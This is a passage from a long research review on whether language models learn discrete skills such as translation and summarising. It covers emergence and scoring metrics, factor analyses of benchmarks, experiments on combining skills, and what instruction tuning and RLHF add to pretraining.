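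This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but it does not account for every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and found some support: on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even at model sizes where the usual scores stayed near chance. But on three tasks where models had to write an answer, the jump remained under scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE can also turn small changes into large ones. BLEU multiplies the match rates for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, so an output with no matching run of four scores zero. In a standard implementation, even a perfect three-word translation scores zero. The distortion is milder for longer texts. If each word is right independently with probability p, BLEU is roughly 100 × p^2.5. It therefore rises from 18 when p is 0.5 to 41 when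 p is 0.7 and 77 when p is 0.9, which is a curve but much more gradual than the jump in perfect answers.

A smoother score, such as the probability of the right option on a multiple-choice test, can also measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that such a test should show whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, which this probability alone does not show. For example, Wei and colleagues found that in three tasks the probabilities of right and wrong options changed together as models grew, then diverged at the size where accuracy rose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that abilities appear once pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when continuous scores are used.

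Evidence on whether translation ability appears suddenly is mixed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists French–English translation among the tasks where switching to a different scoring metric does not explain the jump in performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives few-shot translation as an example of an emergent ability but notes that the suddenness is contested. Wei and colleagues, however, classed translation from an invented language as improving smoothly. They also classed the BIG-Bench task on Swedish and German proverbs as smooth, but the one on Swahili and English proverbs as emergent.

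A real jump in performance might also come from an ability other than the one being tested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues, who say that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

The overall shape of a score curve during training is weak evidence of whether a skill is discrete, because all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual learning look sudden and averaging can hide many separate jumps in a smooth slope. Researchers need more detailed measurements than the total score.

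### Breakthroughs hidden in the average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divided the loss in two ways at once. They followed each token separately, and they also split every change in its loss according to the direction in which the model's weights had moved. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many weights. To a first approximation:

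change in a token's loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in it)

The full method adds a correction for the curvature of the loss. A program then groups tokens whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same piece of learning.

The researchers first tried this on a small transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require carrying a one from the column to the right. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves did not isolate carrying, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. When the researchers also separated the directions, 97% of the digits in one group involved a carry. Of these groups, 36% had a sudden drop after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups from ordinary loss curves.

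Researchers trained a language model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and found groups of predictions that corresponded to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction in the model's parameter space, the loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and rose by a smaller amount on similar-looking phrases that are items in a list. The model seems to have been learning to tell the two apart, which an average over all noun phrases would have partly hidden.

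This is good evidence that learning can be sudden even when the loss curve is smooth, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence that all of language consists of such units, because the researchers chose the final labels by hand after looking for groups that fit a simple grammatical description. The groups are also far smaller than a task, as were the clusters that Michaud and colleagues found.

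### The order in which tasks appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital and translating a word between English and French or Spanish. They then chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks. One turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" into "hello" and reverses it to give "olleh".

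The study tested models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. It gave the tasks, with examples in the prompt, to about 20 saved copies of each model from the first trillion tokens of pretraining. In the main analysis, a model counted as having learned a task at its earliest copy that got more than 80% of answers exactly right.

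Skills appeared in a similar order across models. Copying and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to came first, followed by switching between upper and lower case, then changing word forms, such as "run" to "running". Translating words and other tasks that need stored knowledge came later, and most composite tasks later still. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though some of the models had learned from very different mixtures of text.

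The point at which copying appears in training fits the finding by Körner and colleagues that models first translate words they can copy. Word translation has a fairly regular place in the order in which abilities appear, but it seems to share that place with other kinds of knowledge, so its timing is weaker evidence for a separate translation skill.

The agreement depends on how the researchers define "learned". They also tried a relative threshold, a fraction of the best score that each model ever reached on the task. These are the results for 36 pairs of models:

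| A task counts as learned when the model reaches | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, at three copies in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models. If the threshold is half of a model's best score, a model that never gets more than 10% of words right passes at 5%, which hardly amounts to translating. A model that ends at 90% has to reach 45%. The fixed threshold therefore defines a usable skill more sensibly.

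However, a fixed threshold mixes up when a model learns a task with how hard the task is. The researchers put all the tasks that a model never learned at the end of its order. If every model fails the same hard tasks, this raises the correlation without showing when the models learned the others. The safest reading is that mostly the same tasks are easy or hard for different models, and that models reach a usable level sooner on the easier ones. It is less clear that they follow the same timetable.

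Liu and colleagues found that models learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. The 54 cases include ties, and with only about 20 saved copies of each model, tasks learned some way apart in training could appear to arrive together. These cases are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that models build composites from their parts than the count alone would be.

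All three cases in which a composite task beat both its parts involved finding a first letter. This may have to do with how the researchers set the tasks. The simple task gives a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", and asks for its first letter. The composite task may instead give "hello" and ask for the first letter of the French word, which a model can get right without being able to finish "bonjour".

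### Predicting a learning curve from function vectors

Liu and colleagues also computed a function vector for each task. In most models, they did this by averaging the model's activations over prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted how accuracy on a composite task had risen during training, without using that task's own scores. To do this, they combined the learning curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

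Across 26 composites, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how closely their shapes match. The average error in predicted accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In OLMo-2 7B, R² was 0.99 for translating French words into English capitals, but only 0.51 for translating English words into French capitals.

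Tasks with similar representations therefore tend to develop in similar ways, which links when a skill appears to how the network represents it. But many composite tasks had close relatives in the set. For example, the curve for translating into capitals is easy to guess from the curve for the same translation in lower case. When the researchers based their predictions on simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. The curves for two operations evidently don't capture what a model needs to combine them.

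### Why a combination can come before its parts

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, offer an explanation for composites that arrive early. In the original quantization model, only usefulness determines the order. In theirs, the order also depends on how hard a unit is to learn given what the network already has:

priority of a unit = share of examples that need it ÷ difficulty of learning it next

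Learning one skill can make another appear earlier in training. For example, a network might have difficulty learning the function x⁸ directly but learn it easily once it can square a number, since squaring x three times gives x⁸.

To test the formula, researchers trained a network on odd-or-even problems in which some tasks build on others. When composite tasks were only slightly more common in the training data than their parts, the network learned the parts first. When composites were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently directly, without using the parts. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the change in order came from the data. By the same logic, a language model might learn to translate "good morning" as "bonjour" before it can translate "good".

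In a second experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, and identified 13 candidate units from the way it learned. A simplified model built from these units chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Rarer units tended to appear later in training, as the formula predicts. But number names follow a short set of rules, and they have not tested the theory on natural language or large language models. They also leave open whether complex skills develop gradually by combining many partly learned routines.

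### From single words to whole passages

The tasks in these experiments involve words and short strings. Liu and colleagues test translation only on single words, sometimes combined with a change to the word's letters, and they do not test summarising. The closest task to summarising is to find one fact in a short passage, such as how many apples John gave to Mary. The results therefore do not establish when a model learns to translate or summarise a whole passage, or which it learns first.

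The order found for single-word tasks may be a poor guide to the order for longer texts. To translate a paragraph, a model must also arrange the words, make them agree with each other and stay in the target language throughout. To summarise one, it must choose what to leave out, which translating "hello" doesn't require. These abilities could develop long after word translation, or alongside it.

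Summaries and translations are also harder to score. An exact match is a reasonable test for a single word, but whole passages need graded scores, and each score changes the shape of the learning curve differently. If translation reaches 20 BLEU at a different point in training from when summarising reaches 30 ROUGE, the difference means very little, because there is no reason to treat those two levels as equivalent. It would be more informative to test whether each task improves at a different time from closely related abilities under the same kind of score, for example by comparing translating a paragraph with paraphrasing it in the original language.

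## Whether test scores and combined tasks reveal separate skills

To test whether skills vary independently across models, researchers use factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They take many models' scores on many tests and look for a few hidden abilities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

### How factor analysis works

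Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Translating | Summarising | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 30 |

Translation and summarisation scores have a correlation of 1 across these models, and arithmetic scores have no correlation with either. Factor analysis would find one factor behind the two language tasks. But as with the four sizes of GPT-2, the scores can't show whether the models use one ability for both tasks or two abilities that improve together.

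If we add a fifth model, trained without parallel text, that scores 10 for translating and 55 for summarising, the correlation between the two tasks drops to 0.24. The first four models haven't changed, but the scores now suggest two skills instead of one.

The method treats each score, after rescaling, as a sum:

score on a task = loading₁ × ability₁ + loading₂ × ability₂ + … + a part specific to that task

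A loading measures how strongly a task depends on a factor. If two tasks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 on one factor and share nothing else, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A skill that only one test measures ends up in the last term of the sum, the task-specific part, which the method treats much like noise. A set of tests with only one translation test therefore can't produce a translation factor, even if translation is a separate skill.

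### Three factors, then eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, with 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text).

Summarising fell under the comprehension factor rather than having its own. The two summarising tasks, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, had loadings of 0.91 and 0.85 on comprehension, similar to those for answering questions about a story (0.86) and judging whether a film review was positive (0.84). The 27 tasks did not include translation.

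Pretraining teaches models only to predict text, yet text prediction and comprehension were separate factors. Instruction tuning probably explains part of this separation. The sample mixed base models with instruction-tuned ones, and the tuned models tended to be worse at predicting text and better at reasoning. The language-modelling factor may therefore partly reflect training done after pretraining.

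With so few models, the three-factor description fitted the scores rather poorly. A second method, better suited to small samples, also found three factors, but with a lower loading of CNN/Daily Mail on comprehension (0.47).

Two years later, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. XSum and CNN/Daily Mail again grouped with reading tasks, with loadings of 0.86 and 0.81 on a factor for working with documents. But SQuALity, a test of summarising long documents, loaded mainly on a different factor, together with mathematics problems. Maimon and colleagues suggest that both require exactness, since a small error can spoil the answer.

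This suggests that summarising is not one skill, though the evidence is modest because few tasks loaded strongly on the exactness factor. It fits the finding that copying is nearly enough for some collections of summaries but not for others. There is no comparable evidence about translation, which is not among the tasks most strongly tied to any of the eight factors. The researchers left multilingual tests for future work.

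The factors may also partly reflect the form of the tests. Maimon and colleagues noticed that tasks with fixed options tended to share factors with each other, as did tasks that required written answers. A language model graded all the written answers, so biases in its grading could have made those scores rise and fall together.

### Why the number of factors varies

Other studies find that a single factor explains most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used tests. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every test loaded above 0.76 on it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis of 591 models, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

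The choice of models is one reason for the disagreement. When a sample includes both very small and very large models, size alone can produce a strong general factor. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, size correlated with comprehension at 0.70. Maimon and colleagues used open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, along with commercial models of mostly unknown size, and only one of their eight factors was noticeably linked to size. When models are closer in size, differences in their training affect the scores more.

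The number of dimensions found also depends on the choice of tests. *CogBattery* (2026), which gives models tasks adapted from human psychology, found two dimensions across 54 models with its full set of tasks but only one with 12 key measures. The main dimension in the full set had a correlation of about 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size reduced that dimension's share of the variation from 39% to 27%, but two dimensions remained.

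*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that developers no longer run many early tests on new models, and that newer tests did not exist when the early models came out. A table of scores covering several years therefore has large gaps, and researchers must either leave out some models or tests, or estimate the missing scores.

Finally, the same scores can support more than one description. Suppose two factors are enough to explain a table of reading and mathematics scores. Researchers could call them "reading" and "mathematics" and say that the two abilities tend to go together, or they could call them "general ability" and "better at reading than at mathematics". Both descriptions fit the scores equally well, because the analysis determines how many dimensions there are but not which directions within them to call abilities. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to be correlated,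 while Maimon and colleagues required theirs to be uncorrelated.

Maimon and colleagues found that their eight factors hardly changed when they removed any single task or a random 30% of the models. With six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra ones were redundant. But they describe eight as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, not as the one correct number of skills.

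A strong general factor doesn't show that a model has one general mechanism, because it may only reflect that developers who spend more on training improve everything at once. The close link between a model's knowledge of a language and its BLEU scores may have the same explanation. The models that Shao and colleagues trained with and without bilingual documents are a better test because they differed in training data rather than size. Their translation scores varied far more than most of their other scores.

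### Skill profiles for thousands of models

Researchers can also choose the skills first and then estimate how well each model has mastered them. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this using 3,811 models' answers to 9,523 questions. The questions came from five English-language tests, which covered mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions, but not translating or summarising.

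GPT-4o-mini listed the skills that each question required. This gave 13,276 different labels, which a program grouped into 100 skills. A small neural network then gave each model a mastery score for every skill, chosen to predict which questions the model got right. People checked a sample of 780 labels and agreed in 84% of cases that the question needed the skill.

The researchers use two questions to illustrate what happens when a question involves two skills. One comes from BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. It describes people trading books, so a model has to follow the order of events and keep track of who has which book. The other comes from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and its two skills are meeting a word count and adapting dialogue into Urdu. The table shows how often models answered correctly:

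| Skills the model had mastered | Book-trading question | Instruction question |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| Only the first | 33% | 97% |
| Only the second | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

Having both skills helped far more on the book-trading question than having either one alone, while the first skill was enough for the instruction question. One would expect this pattern if the book-trading question requires two separate skills, but it is only one question, and the researchers present it as an illustration.

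A further check weakens the case for 100 separate skills. A model's mastery of a skill had an average correlation of 0.73 with its accuracy on new questions that needed that skill. This was partly because some models were better overall, and the correlation fell to 0.35 after the researchers accounted for each model's overall accuracy. It fell to 0.02 after they accounted for accuracy on each of 38 subtasks, such as detecting lies or solving algebra problems. The skill profiles therefore contained almost no information beyond how well a model did on each subtask.

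The profiles still helped Arda and colleagues choose a model for each new question. The chosen models were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model. Models evidently have different strengths, which a single overall score would hide. But they may differ in how well they answer particular kinds of test question, rather than in skills that several kinds of question share.

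### Skills found in a model's activations

The skills in these studies depend on categories that people or other language models chose. In an extreme case, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) draws on human psychology to list 91 skills in 14 areas, such as memory, reasoning and understanding what others think. None of the 14 areas is translation or summarising. The researchers intend the taxonomy to organise research and do not claim that models are built this way.

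Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, looked for skills in a model's activations instead. They gave the model 50,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and averaged its activations over each solution. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these averages vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. To name a direction, they showed GPT-5 the solutions at its two ends.

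Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B organised the same solutions somewhat differently. In Llama, the main direction ran from calculations with symbols, as in calculus, to conceptual arguments about things like graphs. In Qwen, it ran from calculus to proofs about strategies in games.

These directions only partly matched school subjects. Llama's second direction, which ran from numerical answers to theory, separated number theory from calculus fairly well, but the first didn't separate any subjects. The model's activations seem to differ more by style of reasoning than by subject.

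Kang and colleagues used the directions to choose training data. They tested each direction with a small amount of fine-tuning, then selected more solutions from the end that worked best. Qwen2.5 3B trained on 10,000 solutions chosen this way averaged 57.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 52.0% for random solutions. The best dataset that other researchers had built around skills described in words gave 56.3%, so the directions' advantage over it was small.

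They also added the main direction to Llama's activations while it solved problems. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. But subtracting the direction also raised the share, to 74.2%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from more varied attempts or some other general effect, rather than from strengthening a particular skill.

This method would find directions even if a model had no discrete skills, because any set of differing activations has a direction along which they differ most. The directions are also continuous, so a solution can lie anywhere between the two ends. The study shows that a model's own way of organising text can help train it, but it does not show that the model has separate skills.

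A model may also have learned something more specific than the skill a test is named after. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in a 1.8-billion-parameter model whose activity correlated with its loss on arithmetic questions. One neuron distinguished multiplication questions that could be answered from the last digit alone. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0, so a model can choose the right option if no other ends in 0. The researchers did not alter the neuron, so they have not shown that the model uses this shortcut. If it does, part of its multiplication score measures the simpler skill of working out the last digit.

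### Why combining skills could be a better test

If skills are separate units, a model should be able to use them in combinations it has never seen. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal gave a mathematical argument that models should learn such combinations easily. They assume that each piece of text requires several skills drawn at random from a large set, and that the reducible part of a model's loss reflects failures to understand particular pieces of text.

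Their argument can be illustrated by joining pieces of text together. If a model fails on a share e of single pieces, it will fail somewhere in a text made of k pieces at most k × e of the time:

error rate on k pieces joined together ≤ k × error rate on one piece

A model that fails on 4% of single pieces will fail on at most 8% of pairs. A larger model that fails on 2% of single pieces will fail on at most 4% of pairs, so it handles pairs at least as well as the smaller model handles single pieces. Arora and Goyal concluded that competence at groups of k skills should emerge at about the same rate as competence at single skills.

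The theory assumes that text draws on separate skills, so it cannot be evidence that they exist. It also assumes that a model's failures are spread fairly regularly across those skills. If combining two skills created difficulties that neither had alone, the model's error rate on single pieces of text would be a poor guide to how well it combines skills.

Yu and colleagues (2023) designed a test called Skill-Mix to measure how well models combine skills. Each prompt gives a random topic and a random set of language skills, such as spatial reasoning and metaphor, and the model must write a short text that uses all of them. With 100 skills there are about 75 million possible groups of five, so a model is unlikely to have seen most of these combinations on a given topic during training. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which Yu and colleagues interpreted as a sign that it was combining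 skills in new ways.

This is good evidence that a model can do more than repeat combinations from its training text. It is weaker evidence that the skills are separate inside the model, because a general ability to write text that fits a description could produce the same result. Language models also graded the texts, and GPT-4 had been trained further after pretraining.

### Skills that work alone but not together

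*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers taught models new skills by training a separate prompt of 20 vectors for each one. In the first set of tasks, the six skills were different ways of changing a string of digits. For example, shifting 26647378 one place to the left gives 66473782, and then swapping neighbouring digits gives 66747328. In a second set, the skills involved editing a name or a total in a short record.

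The researchers then asked for two skills in a fixed order. In one condition, the model read both blocks and had to give the final answer directly. In the other, it applied one skill, and a second run applied the other skill to the result. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Task and model | Both skills in one run | One skill per run |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
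| Digits, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma 3 1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

If two skills each worked 95% of the time and failed independently, about 90% of the combined answers should be right. The actual results are so much lower that the skills must interfere with each other, or the models must lack a way to carry out two steps in one run.

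The position of a block mattered a great deal, since an empty gap of 20 positions between a block and the digits made 63 of 66 digit skills almost useless. The researchers therefore retrained the digit skills with other material inserted at random places. In the smallest model, every skill then worked perfectly alone and kept working when neutral text was added, but the median score for pairs of skills was still 0.3%.

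Training a skill alongside other learned skills worked much better, but mainly when the skill was combined with the exact blocks used in its training. In two Qwen models, the median score for pairs reached 98.0% and 95.3%. The scores fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced the partner blocks with new ones that, used alone, performed the same operations at least 90% of the time. What a skill does alone therefore does not determine how it will work in combination.

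The models did not learn these blocks as skills in pretraining, which could matter. The researchers had given the digit models extra pretraining on some basic operations, and the new skills combined with those operations at a median of 100% in either order. But the researchers had also trained the new skills next to those operations, so familiarity could explain this success just as well as pretraining could.

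Written instructions also combined better than trained blocks in some cases. The researchers gave the largest Qwen model written procedures, with worked examples, for the record-editing skills. For 16 of the 18 pairs of edits that affected different parts of the record, the model did about as well making both edits in one run as in two. It still had trouble when the second edit depended on the result of the first.

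### Separate units or a skill of combining

A model may fail to combine two skills because using one changes how the other works, which would mean the skills are not independent. It may also fail because it has not learned to combine them, even though both are intact. The models succeeded in the two-run condition, so they did not lack either skill, but this result is consistent with both explanations.

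If combining were a general skill that the models had yet to learn, practice with some pairs should help with others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports a test of this with one set of digit skills in the smallest model. After training on combined examples, the model got 90.4% of answers right for the pairs it had practised, but only 10.4% for pairs whose first skill was missing from the practice, compared with 5.7% before the training. The model seems in this case to have learned particular combinations, not a general way of combining. A larger model with more varied practice might do better.

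Training a model to combine skills can also damage one of them. After training on eight examples of a pair, the model usually succeeded less than a quarter of the time when using the skill that the researchers had adjusted by itself. Training on the original task alongside the pair largely prevented this. A skill can therefore seem to merge into a larger one and stop working reliably by itself, at least when the training covers only the combination.

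Earlier results for translation are also mixed. Todd and colleagues could not combine function vectors for simpler tasks into a useful one for translating the last word in a list. Lasnier and colleagues could combine attention heads for meaning from one translation direction with those for language from another, but each set of heads handles only part of translation.

Researchers could test translating and summarising in the same way, by asking a base model for a French summary of an English article. Suppose the model writes a good English summary of 80% of articles and translates 90% of those summaries well. If the failures are independent, it should write a good French summary directly about 72% of the time. A much lower figure would suggest that the tasks interfere with each other or that the model can't combine them. A figure close to 80% would suggest that the same articles cause both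 kinds of failure, either because the tasks share mechanisms or because those articles are hard to understand. A result of 72% would fit two separate skills but wouldn't prove that they exist, since a model with a single general ability might also make independent errors about what to include and how to say it in French.

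## What later training adds to skills from pretraining

Chat assistants respond to requests far more reliably than base models because developers train them further after pretraining. The usual first step is instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. The loss is the one used in pretraining, but counted only over the response:

loss = −log p(response | instruction)

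On one view, later training mainly brings out what a model learned from pretraining. The base model can already summarise, and it only has to learn that "Summarise this article" is a request to carry out rather than text to continue, such as the start of a worksheet. Another view is that later training teaches something new, such as how to write a summary without inventing facts. An assistant's skills are good evidence of what prediction alone can teach if the first view is right, but they may be weak evidence if the second is.

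### Summarising and translating in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that the reward model gave its responses higher scores.

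Summarising made up 4.2% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, which is more than a thousand prompts. Some were a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", while others included instructions such as "Summarize this for a second-grade student". Translation had no separate category. The researchers list "Translate this sentence to Spanish" as an example of rewriting, which made up 6.6% of prompts. Over 96% of the data was in English. InstructGPT was therefore trained directly on summarising but probably very little on translating.

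The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. In an example that shows why, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but GPT-3's failure is typical of a base model.

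On public tests, the results for the two tasks moved in opposite directions. These are the scores for the versions with 175 billion parameters, with ROUGE-L converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Version | French to English, no examples (BLEU) | French to English, 15 examples (BLEU) | News summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned on written responses | 36.9 | 35.1 | 22.5 |
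| Reinforcement learning added | 24.2 | 26.6 | 22.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in | 34.3 | 36.8 | 22.0 |

Reinforcement learning on human preferences lowered the translation score by more than a third compared with GPT-3, while the summarising score rose slightly. Adding 15 worked examples to the prompt raised the translation score by only 2.4 points, so the drop was not merely a failure to recognise requests to translate.

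This is some evidence that later training can affect the two skills differently, but BLEU may exaggerate the damage to translation if a model trained to please readers phrases its translations more freely. Nobody rated the translations by hand. The summarising result is also uncertain, because Ouyang and colleagues report identical scores for news articles and Reddit posts at every model size, which suggests an error in one set.

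Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning prevented about two thirds of the loss in translation without examples. The training then maximised a sum of three terms:

objective = predicted reward − β × drift from the fine-tuned model + γ × log p(pretraining text)

where β and γ set the strength of the last two terms. The drift term alone could not protect the model's older abilities. With a small version of the model, the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value, and scores on two reading tests still did not fully recover. Apparently the model needed continued practice at predicting ordinary text. Qorib and colleagues saw a more extreme case in small models, which lost the ability to translate once the parallel text in their training ran out.

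### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that later training adds little, in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for later training.

Researchers fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Of the pairs, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks that included summarising and paraphrasing. They did no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43%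 of comparisons with GPT-4 and 58% of comparisons with Google's Bard.

The most informative comparison is between LIMA and a copy of the same base model that the researchers fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another project. People tended to prefer LIMA, so whatever the model learned from the larger dataset did not make up for that dataset's lower quality. In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not change ChatGPT's ratings, but using more varied prompts and better responses did.

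LIMA's performance in conversation is the clearest sign of an ability that was already present. None of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model much about the subjects people discuss, but they can teach it that later messages refer to earlier ones.

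LIMA's success is weaker evidence about particular skills. Its test prompts mostly asked for advice, explanations and creative writing, where a fluent, well-organised answer can please a reader without being hard to produce. The human study did not include the untuned LLaMA model, so it doesn't measure how much the 1,000 examples changed. Zhou and colleagues also say LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such results show only that simple methods work to some degree, not that everything a model gains from later training is superficial.

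### Training without instructions

If the base model already connects requests with suitable responses, fine-tuning should work even when the requests are missing. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on the responses from LIMA's dataset with the requests left blank. The training loss was −log p(response), so the models got no information from this training about which response answers which request.

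They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on the full pairs, using another language model as the judge. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
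| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone came close to full instruction tuning. Some responses begin by rephrasing the request, which could have shown the model how the two are related, but removing most of this rephrasing left the result for OLMo almost unchanged. The base models also already tended to assign higher probabilities to suitable answers. Base Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to an instruction's real response than to a response to some other instruction 80% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did. A base model can rank these responses correctly and still not produce an answer if it assigns a higher probability to a different kind of text, such as another question.

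A model fine-tuned only to write poems from their titles could still answer, in prose, a question about how US states got their names. Fine-tuning on chess did not have this effect, perhaps because nearly every game opens with one of a few moves, so the model learned to produce chess whatever the prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried changing Llama 2's behaviour without any training. They multiplied its probability for each word by a second probability from three handwritten rules:

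new probability of a word ∝ probability from Llama 2 × probability from the rules

One rule gradually made the response more likely to end. Another discouraged repeated words, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 words by fixed amounts. For example, it made "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often began refusals with them. Together, the rules raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. None of them refers to the content of a request, so Llama 2's ability to answer a question about kickball must have come from pretraining.

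A 24% win rate means the model lost about three quarters of the comparisons, and many of its answers were mediocre. The instruction-tuned model it was compared with was also modest, having been trained on only 1,030 examples. The experiment therefore shows that a base model needs little change to follow basic instructions, but it doesn't rule out that later training can add much more.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It reports that inserting a few stylistic words such as "Sure" narrows a base model's range of likely continuations to about that of a tuned model. However, this measures how predictable the text becomes, not whether the answers are correct.

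### How much information a model needs

"Superficial" is a vague word, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with a quantity. They asked how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model:

complexity of a task at a given score = length of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model

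The program might contain a prompt, training examples or added weights, all compressed. Nobody can calculate the exact minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked, and their figures are upper limits.

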